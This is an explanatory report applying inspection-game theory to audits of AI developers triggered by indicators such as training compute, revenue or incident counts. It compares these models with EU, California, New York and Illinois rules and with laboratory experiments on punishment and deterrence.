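# Auditing AI developers when an aggregate indicator crosses a threshold: inspection-game models

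## The inspection game: why occasional audits leave some violations

Regulators rarely have enough inspectors to check every company all the time. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, and environmental agencies visit a small share of factories. A regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies that train and release large AI models, would face the same shortage. It could stretch its staff by tracking an aggregate indicator, an easily monitored summary figure such as the computing power used to train models or the number of reported incidents, and sending auditors only when the indicator crosses a threshold. The rule that starts the audits is called a trigger.

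Whether a trigger deters violations depends on how developers respond to it and on whether the regulator then does what it said it would. The standard model for this comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In this model, called an inspection game, an inspector decides whether to pay for an inspection and the inspected party decides whether to comply. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). Some violations persist even in the simplest version, which has one regulator, one developer and no indicator.

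### The players and what they stand to lose

Suppose the law requires a developer to run safety tests before it releases a model and to fix any problems they reveal. The developer either complies or skips the work. An audit is a costly examination of one developer that shows whether it complied. Specialists might spend weeks reviewing internal records, interviewing staff and rerunning tests. Few people can do that work, and it also takes up the developer's time. If most developers comply anyway, most of the money spent on audits goes to confirming compliance.

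Franckx (2002), in *Environmental Enforcement with Endogenous Ambient Monitoring*, solved this game for polluting firms and an environmental agency, as the baseline for a larger model in which the agency can first measure pollution across the whole area. The paper is about pollution only, but the algebra carries over to AI if safety testing takes the place of pollution abatement. It needs these quantities:

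- c, the developer's cost of complying
- F, the fine for a violation that an audit uncovers
- b, the regulator's cost of one audit
- Δ, the regulator's benefit from auditing a violator
- D, the extra harm from one violation

Δ is the least obvious of them, and Franckx allows several readings. The careers of the agency's staff may depend on how many violators they catch, or the staff may take moral satisfaction in fining them. Or the agency may have the power to force a violator to comply immediately, in which case Δ is the net benefit of doing so. The agency does not receive the fine, so Δ does not depend on F.

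In each cell of the table below, the developer's payoff comes first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −c, −b | −c, 0 |
| Developer violates | −F, Δ − b − D | 0, −D |

The game is interesting only if F is larger than c and Δ is larger than b. If the fine were smaller than the cost of complying, a developer would violate even if an audit were certain. If audits cost more than they brought in, the regulator would never audit and, as Franckx shows, no developer would comply.

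For example, let c = 2, F = 10, b = 3 and Δ = 10, in units of, say, a million dollars. These values are invented for illustration.

### Why neither side can settle on one choice

A pure strategy is a choice that a player makes with certainty. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the table at least one player would gain by switching.

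1. The developer complies and the regulator audits. The audit costs 3 and finds nothing, so the regulator would do better to stay at home.
2. The developer complies and the regulator stays at home. The developer is paying 2 to avoid a fine that nobody will impose, so it would do better to violate.
3. The developer violates and the regulator stays at home. An audit would now bring in 10 for a cost of 3, so the regulator would do better to audit.
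4. The developer violates and the regulator audits. The developer loses 10 where compliance would have cost it 2, so it would do better to comply, which leads back to the start.

The harm D does not affect the regulator's choice between auditing and not auditing. The developer has already complied or violated by the time the regulator decides, so −D appears in both cells of the bottom row. A regulator may care greatly about the harm and still have no reason to audit a developer it expects to comply. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe the same cycle, in which one player always wants to switch to a move that upsets the other, whatever the outcome.

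### The mixed equilibrium

The remaining possibility is that both sides act unpredictably. Each uses a mixed strategy, meaning it chooses among its actions with set probabilities. Let p be the probability that the developer complies and q the probability that the regulator audits it.

The regulator randomises only if auditing and not auditing are equally good for it. An audit costs b and brings in Δ when the developer has violated, which happens with probability 1 − p. The two options are equal when

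(1 − p)Δ = b, so p = 1 − b/Δ.

The developer, for its part, randomises only if complying and violating cost it the same. Complying costs c for certain, and violating costs F with probability q. The two are equal when

qF = c, so q = c/F.

With the example's numbers, the developer complies with probability 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 and the regulator audits it with probability 2/10 = 0.20. If developers complied more often than that, an audit would bring in less than 3 on average, so the regulator would stop auditing and developers could violate without penalty. The regulator would audit everyone if developers complied less often, because an audit would then bring in more than 3 on average. Some violations have to remain because the regulator would have no reason to audit if every developer complied.

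With five such developers and no shared indicator, each developer's risk of an audit does not depend on what the others do, so the regulator plays the same two-player game five times. On average, 1.5 of the five developers violate in each round. The regulator carries out an average of one audit per round, at a cost of 3, and catches 0.3 violators, so four violations in five go unpunished. The chance that all five comply in the same round is 0.70 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Auditing all five every round would cost 15 and stop the violations, but a regulator that decides round by round would not keep doing so once there were no violations to find.

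These figures assume that an audit never misses a violation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead let an inspection succeed with probability λ, which divides both the equilibrium audit rate and the equilibrium violation rate by λ. If audits in the example catch only half of the violations they examine, the audit rate has to double to 0.40 to keep developers indifferent, and compliance falls to 1 − 3/(0.5 × 10) = 0.40. Less reliable audits therefore have to be more frequent, and more violations still occur. This may matter a good deal for AI, where methods for testing models are still developing.

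Real players may also never reach these rates. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of the same form between two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to flag the answers. The game has the same kind of mixed equilibrium, but the models' gradual learning does not in general settle there, so the researchers adjust the rewards as training proceeds. Although these players are AI systems rather than companies, the finding is a reason to treat 0.70 and 0.20 as, at best, long-run averages around which actual behaviour may swing.

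### What a higher fine does

The compliance rate, 1 − b/Δ, does not depend on the fine. Suppose the legislature doubles F from 10 to 20. At the old audit rate of 0.20, violating would now cost a developer 4 on average against 2 for complying, so every developer would comply. Audits would then find nothing, so the regulator would cut back, and it could keep cutting until the audit rate reached 2/20 = 0.10, where developers are again indifferent. Compliance then returns to 0.70. The higher fine saves the public money, since the regulator spends 1.5 per round on the five developers instead of 3, but the number of violations stays the same.

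In this model, the developers' behaviour changes only if the regulator's payoffs change. If audits cost 1 instead of 3, compliance rises to 0.90. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives alter only the other side's behaviour.

This result depends on the inspector not keeping the fine. In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve, the inspector does keep it, so a larger fine makes inspections more rewarding and lowers the equilibrium rate of violation. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also predict that fines deter non-compliance, which can hold in this kind of game only if the fine enters the inspector's own payoff. Fines did deter non-compliance in their experiment.

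### What happened in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experimental design to test the counterintuitive claim that heavier punishment leaves crime unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) reported two experiments on the claim, with 196 subjects and 5,880 decisions.

The subjects first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors for all 30 periods and formed new groups of four each period. Two members of each group could steal from each other, with the thief gaining 5 points and the victim losing 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to inspect and earned 10 for finding a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half, rising midway through one experiment and falling midway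 through the other.

In equilibrium the theft rate is 5/10, or 50%, whatever the punishment. The inspection rate is 5/6, or 83%, under the light punishment and 5/25, or 20%, under the heavy one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the period averages.

| | Equilibrium | Punishment raised midway | Punishment lowered midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
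| Theft, heavy punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often when the punishment was heavy, but by much less than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, although the theory predicts no change. These two results are consistent with each other. Under the heavy punishment, inspection rates of 31% to 56% meant that the average penalty for a theft worth 5 points was about 8 to 14 points. Under the light punishment, it was 3 to 4 points, so stealing was worthwhile. People responded to this difference, but only weakly, since at least a third still stole under the heavy punishment, when stealing lost them points on average.

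Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who learn from experience. Fully rational players' rates swung widely but averaged out to the equilibrium rates. The simulation matched the human pattern when about half of each decision was random. On this account, punishment deterred theft because the inspectors were not calculating enough to cut their inspections as much as fully rational players would.

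*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 675 people in groups of three, in which one member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. That person knew the sanction, between 100 and 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection, which another member, the enforcer, set at between 25% and 85% at their own or shared expense. When people chose the sanction, enforcers set higher detection rates alongside higher sanctions, whereas the inspection game predicts lower rates. When a computer drew the sanction at random, detection rates were not linked to sanctions. Potential takers expected roughly the same chance of detection at every sanction level, and they took less as the sanction rose.

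This is weaker evidence against the model than it may look. The enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone, so there was no monetary Δ, and self-interest alone would have led them to pick the cheapest detection rate every time. There were also only four deliberate choices of the highest sanction. The experiment does suggest that enforcers have motives besides the payoffs in the table, and that the people they police do not work out how a new fine will affect the audit rate.

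Higher fines could still reduce violations by AI developers. They did so in the laboratory, at least partly because inspectors kept inspecting more often than was in their own interest. A large company with a legal department and years of dealings with the same regulator may well estimate the true audit rate better than volunteers playing for about ten euros. The more closely its reasoning fits the model, the less a higher fine will achieve if the regulator is free to cut back on audits.

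### Announcing the audit rate and sticking to it

So far the regulator has decided on each audit as it comes up. The outcome changes if the regulator has commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to an audit policy that it would later prefer to drop.

Suppose the regulator announces that it will audit each of the five developers with probability 0.21, and the developers believe it. The expected fine for a violation is then 0.21 × 10 = 2.1, which is more than the compliance cost of 2, so all five comply. The regulator spends an average of 3.15 per round on audits, slightly more than the 3 it spent before, and the average number of violations drops from 1.5 to zero. Any audit probability above 0.20 is enough to make all five comply. Raising the fine also becomes useful again, because with F = 20 the audit probability only has to be just above 0.10.

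*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) develops this idea for an inspector who can announce a mixed strategy in advance. Only the inspector can do this, because the inspected party has promised to do its duty and cannot openly threaten to break its word. Similarly, a developer legally required to run safety tests can hardly announce that it will skip them with some probability. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector's advance announcement, or "leadership", as a natural fit for inspection problems in general.

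The regulator will not want to carry out the announced audits. Once all five developers comply, each audit costs 3 and finds nothing, so cancelling it looks like a saving. Developers who foresee the cancellation will not believe the announcement, and the game goes back to 0.70 and 0.20. To make the announcement credible, something outside the regulator's day-to-day discretion, such as a statute, has to hold the regulator to the announced rate.

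### Origin in the nuclear test-ban talks

Inspection games grew out of arms control. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and underground tests were the sticking point. Seismographs could pick up tremors cheaply and from far away, but the American government held that small underground explosions could escape detection, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Inspectors would have to visit the site to be sure whether a test had taken place. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three visits a year to suspicious seismic events. The United States first asked for 10 to 20 and came down to seven, according to *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984).

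Dresher's RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) modelled this as a game. The inspector may examine a fixed number of events in a longer series, and the other side may hide a violation anywhere in the series. The other side can also count the inspections, so it knows when none are left. Von Stengel's general solution lets us compare the two quotas. The comparison here assumes ten suspicious events in a year (an invented number) and scores the inspector +1 for a violation it catches, −1 for one it misses and 0 if there is none. With three inspections, the inspector should examine the first event with probability 0.26, and its average score is −0.48. With seven, the probability is 0.48 and the average score is −0.04, so cheating brings almost no gain on average.

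Commitment helps here as well. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as any inspections remain. After the last one, it can violate freely, and a regulator with a fixed yearly number of audits could face the same problem. The negotiators never resolved the difference between three and seven inspections, and the partial ban they agreed on still allowed underground testing.

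## What counts as an aggregate trigger

Seismographs gave the test-ban negotiators an inexpensive reading, but the example with five developers has so far had no equivalent. Whether audits based on such a reading deter anyone depends on what it measures and who can influence it. In policy debates, "threshold" and "trigger" refer to several different arrangements, which give developers different incentives.

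### The rule in symbols

A trigger consists of an indicator X, a threshold T and two audit probabilities. The regulator audits a developer with probability q₀ while X is below T, and with a higher probability q₁ once X reaches T. In the simplest case q₀ is 0 and q₁ is 1, so the regulator audits no developers while X is below T and all of them once X reaches it. If q₀ is greater than zero, it is a random floor, a minimum audit probability that applies at every value of X.

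Let r be the probability that the indicator reaches T when a particular developer violates. If the regulator sticks to the rule, that developer complies when the expected fine is larger than the cost of complying:

[q₀ + (q₁ − q₀)r]F > c.

With the earlier figures (c = 2 and F = 10) and the purest form of the rule, r only has to be above 0.20, so an alarm that went off for one violation in four would be enough.

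How much the regulator saves depends on the false-alarm rate, which is how often X reaches T when the developer has complied. If X reaches T as often for compliant developers as for violators, each audit deters no more than a random audit would.

### Whose activity the indicator adds up

An industry-wide indicator is a sum over all developers, such as the number of incidents across the sector in a quarter. A high value shows that something has gone wrong, but not which developers caused it. Pollution economists call such an indicator "ambient", because it resembles a measurement of air or water that several factories share. A per-developer proxy summarises one developer or one model, so the regulator knows whom to audit when the proxy crosses its threshold. The usual example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

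The word "aggregate" blurs the difference between per-developer figures and totals across developers, because nearly all of these figures are sums. The EU's threshold applies to one model's cumulative compute across all stages of training. California adds a company's revenue to that of its affiliates. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests a trigger based on "aggregate" annual spending, meaning one company's spending on all its research. All three are per-developer proxies, because none combines the figures of rival developers.

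The two kinds of indicator create different games. In another invented example with the five developers, the indicator counts violations exactly, and the regulator has committed to auditing all five whenever the count reaches two. If the other four comply, a developer can skip its safety tests and save 2, since one violation triggers no audits. The other four then have no incentive to do the same, because a second violation would trigger audits and cost the new violator 10. The only stable outcomes in pure strategies have exactly one violator, who free-rides on the others' compliance. Every developer would like to be that violator, so each has to guess what its rivals will do.

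Lowering the threshold to one would close this gap, but the regulator might then have to audit all five developers to find a single violator. If the indicator were less exact, one accident at a compliant company could also trigger audits of all five.

With a per-developer proxy, a developer's choice depends on how far it is from the threshold and no longer on what its rivals do. Suppose the regulator audits every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody else. Above the threshold an audit is certain, so the developer pays 2 to comply. Below it, the developer can skip the tests without penalty. A developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations will shrink the training run to just under the threshold if the smaller model loses it less than 2 in revenue. A developer that had planned to use ten times the threshold probably won't, because such a large cut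 would cost it far more than the tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep models just below compute thresholds in this way, helped by unsettled questions about what counts as training. They expect regulators to respond by investigating how companies train their models, which would burden both sides without making anyone safer. If they are right, verifying this otherwise cheap indicator would require expensive audits.

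### Timing, discretion and what follows

Indicators also differ in how early a regulator can learn of them. Compute and spending are early indicators, because a regulator can learn of them before a model has harmed anyone. Compute is especially convenient because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (George Washington Journal of Law & Technology) points out. Incidents are late indicators, because most come to light only after something has gone wrong.

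As the formula above shows, an early indicator such as training compute crosses the threshold equally often whether or not developers comply. A developer that runs every safety test trains its model with about as much compute as one that skips them all. High compute is a reason to look at a developer, because a violation there could do more harm, but it is not evidence of a violation. Incidents can be such evidence, although compliant developers have accidents too.

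A statute may set the threshold as a number, or the regulator may decide what counts as high after seeing the data. In the second case, the regulator audits when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If an audit costs 3 and auditing a violator yields a benefit of 10, it audits whenever it thinks the probability of a violation is above 30%. Developers can't be sure of staying just below an unpublished threshold, so this approach is harder to evade than a statutory number. But it is also harder to make the regulator audit, because it has made no commitment and can always find a reason not to.

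Crossing the threshold can trigger either scrutiny or duties. A trigger for scrutiny makes an audit more likely, while a trigger for duties makes a rule apply to the developer, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan, whether or not anyone checks compliance. Only a trigger for scrutiny fits the definition at the start of this section. A developer that stays below the threshold saves the cost of complying under either kind. This is lawful under a trigger for duties, but under a trigger for scrutiny the developer is breaking a rule that nobody is checking. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", but most legislators have so far used such thresholds to impose duties.

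### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, into two tiers, with the upper tier for models that pose "systemic risk". A threshold of 10^23 operations helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *Article 51* of the Act (European Commission text, consolidated to 27 July 2026) presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

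*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the procedure for a model that crosses that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also place a model in the upper tier on its own initiative. The criteria for this, in the copy of the Act's Annex XIII at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the kinds of input and output that the model handles. A developer that stops just short of 10^25 operations therefore avoids the presumption of systemic risk but may still have to meet the upper tier's duties. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation,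 as algorithms and hardware improve.

None of this starts an audit. The closest thing to an audit in the Act is an evaluation by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text says the AI Office "may" evaluate a model, either because the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. A panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, can send the AI Office an alert, and one permitted ground is that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. But under Article 90, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the panel "may" send the alert and the Commission "may" then use its powers, so a model could cross the compute threshold and the panel could send an alert without anyone opening an evaluation.

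*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows the European Commission to ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, once an evaluation starts. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. These powers should make audits less likely to miss a violation, which matters because unreliable audits have to be more frequent.

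The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "technical compliance dialogues" with companies remain its first choice, and that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. In this report's terms, the EU has a fixed trigger for duties, but the regulator sets its own threshold for audits case by case. Developers do not know where the audit threshold lies, and it could be so high that the regulator rarely audits anyone.

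### The American state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines two per-developer proxies, training compute and revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

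The statute does not require audits. An earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits, but only from 2030, so that a new profession of AI auditors had time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the final version, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. If complying costs $2 million, as in the running example, one such penalty would not make compliance worthwhile even if the violation were certain to be discovered. In the EU, a company with a turnover of $500 million could face a fine of up to €15 million.

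The legislature set both of California's thresholds in statute. From 2027, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The state government may want to go further than SB 53. On 18 November 2026, it published recommendations for new legislation that include ongoing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

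New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests. The bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of the Californian text but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with this office, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of costs. New York will therefore have a standing supervisor with a list of the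 developers it supervises, but the law still does not require audits.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins calls it the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The revenue threshold is again $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

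In the notation above, Illinois has set q₁ to 1 and left nobody any discretion about whether to audit. This fixes the weak point of the announced audit rate in the basic game, where the regulator could quietly cut back when audits stopped finding violations. But a developer's conduct doesn't alter the schedule, so a company with no incidents in a year gets the same yearly audit as one with many.

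Congress could still override the state laws. No federal statute had done so by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The pending FRONTIER Act would bar new obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, but one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

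### Triggers based on a company's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, because the compute used to train a model is becoming a poorer guide to what it can do. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect that list to change more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would not have to revise the threshold as often.

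A spending threshold may also be harder to avoid than a compute threshold. A developer can cut a training run by a tenth to stay under a compute threshold, but a company that keeps its whole research budget below $1 billion risks falling behind its rivals. The more obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the company in two and divide the spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat such companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that a split would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. California's revenue test already guards against a simple split by counting affiliates.

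They leave open what should follow once a company crosses the threshold, but mention options ranging from publishing information to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo. They also discuss hybrids, such as a rule for any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and spends more than a set amount. The California and New York laws have a similar design but use revenue instead of spending.

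| Rule | Indicator | What it sums over | What crossing the line starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 | One model | Duties; evaluation only if the AI Office chooses |
| California SB 53 | Compute above 10^26; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | One model; one company and its affiliates | Duties |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Duties, including a filing and a fee |
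| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Revenue above $500 million, for frontier developers | One company | Duties and a yearly audit |
| Research-spending proposal | Spending above $1 billion | One company | Left open |

Every line in the table is a per-developer proxy and an early indicator. Only the Illinois line leads to an audit without a further decision by an official.

### What an industry-wide trigger would look like

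From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's new office must do the same from 2028. California's Attorney General must also publish a combined account of whistleblower reports. Neither state has attached a threshold to these figures, so the law would not oblige anyone to audit a developer even if the number of incidents tripled.

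A legislature could turn such a count into a trigger by adding a clause. In an invented example with invented numbers, if developers and the public together report five or more critical safety incidents in a quarter, the regulator must, within 60 days, draw two large frontier developers by lot and audit them. The count would have to be quarterly or monthly, because a yearly report could arrive long after the violations behind it. Incidents will also become more frequent as more people use AI, even if developers are no more careless, so the threshold would need regular revision or would have to be set per million users.

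A trigger has to be industry-wide only when nobody can trace the harm to its source. An aggregate figure may hide developers' identities from the public but not from the regulator. When a developer reports its own incident, the office that receives the report knows whose model was involved, so it can audit the developer with the most incidents instead of waiting for the total to reach five and then choosing a developer at random. Both states also let members of the public report incidents, and the victims of a cyberattack may be able to tell that an AI system carried it out without knowing whose system it was. A count of such cases is the closest AI equivalent to a pollution reading taken downstream of several factories.

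In the running example, auditing two of the five developers, chosen at random, costs 6, compared with 15 for auditing all five. It also lowers the chance that any one violator is audited after the alarm to 0.40, so the expected fine is 4r, and r has to be above 0.50 for a developer to comply. The cheaper response therefore works only if the indicator detects violations more reliably than it would need to if all five were audited.

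With a shared count, r is the chance that the total reaches the threshold when this developer violates, so it depends on how many incidents the other developers have caused. A developer that expects the others to cause few incidents this quarter can skip its tests at little risk, but doing so could be risky if the count is already at four.

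## The model solved: reading an industry-wide indicator before auditing

When audits depend on an industry-wide count, a developer considering skipping its safety tests has to guess what its rivals will do. Franckx solved this problem for factories whose pollution mixes in the same air or water. *Ambient inspections in environmental enforcement* (Franckx, 2001) gives the main result for any number of firms. All of them comply with the same probability, and the agency inspects every firm if pollution exceeds a threshold that the model determines. The 2002 paper that supplied the basic game gives the full derivation.

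Neither paper is about AI, so applying the result to developers is only an illustration. With the running example's five developers and invented costs (c = 2, F = 10, b = 3, Δ = 10), compliance rises from 0.70 to about 0.95, and the regulator carries out far fewer audits.

### The order of moves

Each round has three steps.

1. All n developers decide at the same time whether to comply. None of them can see what the others choose.
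2. The regulator pays a to read the indicator, which gives the exact number of developers that complied but not their names.
3. The regulator decides whom to audit, and every violator it audits pays the fine F.

Everyone knows the costs, the fine and the number of developers. In this version the regulator always reads the indicator, and the developers know this. In Franckx's full model, the regulator may decide not to read it.

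The payoffs are the same as in the basic game, apart from the regulator's extra cost a.

The regulator has made no promise about audits, so after reading the indicator it does whatever is best for it. Developers can work out its choice in advance.

### Why the regulator audits everyone or no one

Suppose the indicator shows that j developers complied, so that n − j violated. The regulator can't tell the developers apart, so it has to treat each of them as a violator with probability (n − j)/n. Auditing one of them costs b and brings in Δ(n − j)/n on average. The audit pays when

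b < Δ(n − j)/n.

The calculation is the same for every developer, so either every audit is worth its cost or none is. The table shows the calculation for five developers, with each audit costing 3.

| Violators | Chance that any given developer is one | Average benefit of an audit | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | No audits |
| 1 | 20% | 2 | No audits |
| 2 | 40% | 4 | Audit all five |
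| 3 or more | 60% or more | 6 or more | Audit all five |

In the second row, the regulator knows that a developer has broken the rule but audits no one, because auditing all five would cost 15 and catching the one violator is worth only 10. With two violators, catching both would be worth 20, which is more than the audits cost.

An audit becomes less attractive as more developers comply, so the regulator audits everyone if at most k developers comply and no one if more than k do. Rearranging the inequality gives j < n(1 − b/Δ), so k is the largest whole number below that limit. In the example, the limit is 5 × 0.70 = 3.5, so k is 3. Franckx sets aside the rare cases where the limit is a whole number and the regulator is indifferent.

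The quantity 1 − b/Δ is the compliance rate from the basic game. In that game, the regulator audited only if it expected fewer than 70% of developers to comply. Here it applies the same cutoff to the share that actually complied in this round.

In the earlier example of an industry-wide count, the regulator also started audits at two violations, because it had committed to that number. In Franckx's model nobody has to impose the threshold, since it depends only on the number of developers, the cost of an audit and the benefit of catching a violator, and not on the size of the fine or the harm D.

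### How often developers comply

Now take a single developer. Complying costs it c. If it violates, any compliant developers must be among the other n − 1, and the regulator will audit if at most k of them complied. The developer is indifferent between complying and violating when

c/F = the probability that at most k of the other n − 1 developers comply.

If each of the others complies independently with probability p, the right-hand side is a sum of binomial probabilities:

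Σ C(n − 1, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − 1 − j), for j from 0 to k,

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to pick j developers out of n − 1. The sum is 1 when p is 0, because the regulator would certainly audit. It falls steadily as p rises and reaches 0 when p is 1, provided that it takes at least two violators to start audits. Exactly one value of p therefore satisfies the equation.

With five developers and k = 3, the sum is the probability that at most three of the other four comply. This is the probability that not all four comply, which is 1 − p⁴. Setting this equal to 2/10 gives p⁴ = 0.80, so p is about 0.946.

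To see why compliance settles there, suppose a developer believed that each of its four rivals complied 98% of the time. The chance that at least one would violate is then about 8%, so the developer would skip the tests, because that would save it 2 and add only 0.8 in expected fines. If it believed that each rival complied only 90% of the time, the chance would be about 34% and the expected fine 3.4, so it would run the tests.

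The average number of violations per round falls from 1.5 to 0.27. All five developers comply in 76% of rounds, up from 17%. The regulator averages 0.13 audits per round instead of one, which cuts its audit bill from 3 to 0.40, although it now also pays for the indicator.

These figures describe an equilibrium in which all developers use the same strategy. Franckx considers only such equilibria in the model with n firms, to keep the analysis tractable, although his earlier work on two firms also found equilibria in which the firms' strategies differ.

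A laboratory experiment by Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), reported in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, gives the idea some support. It compared ordinary random inspections with a policy that let the agency first check the overall level of pollution. The preliminary check made enforcement more efficient overall, but by less than expected when the agency could not commit to its announced inspections.

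### A trigger that rarely fires

At a compliance rate of 0.946, 76% of rounds have no violator, 22% have one and 2.6% have two or more. The regulator audits only when there are two or more, which is about one round in 38. Audits are this rare even though a developer will comply only if violating would carry at least a 20% chance of an audit.

The 2.6% is an average over all rounds, and in most of them every developer complies. A developer deciding whether to violate needs to know the chance of an audit in a round where it does violate. Audits start when at least two developers violate, so if it violates, only one of the other four has to violate too. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

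A compliant developer is audited only if at least two of the other four violate, which happens 1.6% of the time. Violating makes an audit about twelve times as likely, even though the indicator does not show which developers violated. In the basic game, a developer faced a 20% risk of audit whether or not it complied, and most audits went to compliant developers. With the trigger, 41% of audits find a violation, compared with 30% in the basic game.

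Four violations in five still go unpunished, because the audit risk that leaves a developer indifferent is c/F in both games. The gain comes from fewer violations and fewer wasted audits.

If a real regulator followed this pattern, a legislature might reasonably question the need for an audit team. If each round lasted three months, audits would take place about once every nine and a half years. Between one set of audits and the next, the indicator would show a single violation about eight times, and the regulator would do nothing each time.

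The team would also have to be large enough to audit all five developers at once. If it can audit only two, chosen at random, the trigger has to fire for half of a developer's violations to keep that developer indifferent between violating and complying, as in the earlier lottery example. That requires 1 − p⁴ = 0.50, and compliance drops to 0.84. If the team can audit only one, a violator's chance of being audited could never exceed 0.20, so the expected fine would never exceed the cost of complying.

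*Incorporating monitoring technology and on-site inspections into an n-person inspection game* (Deutsch, Goldberg and Perlman, 2019) models a regulator with a fixed budget for monitoring and inspecting several enterprises. The regulator first decides whether to invest in monitoring technology to supplement its inspections.

### Fines and audit costs swap roles

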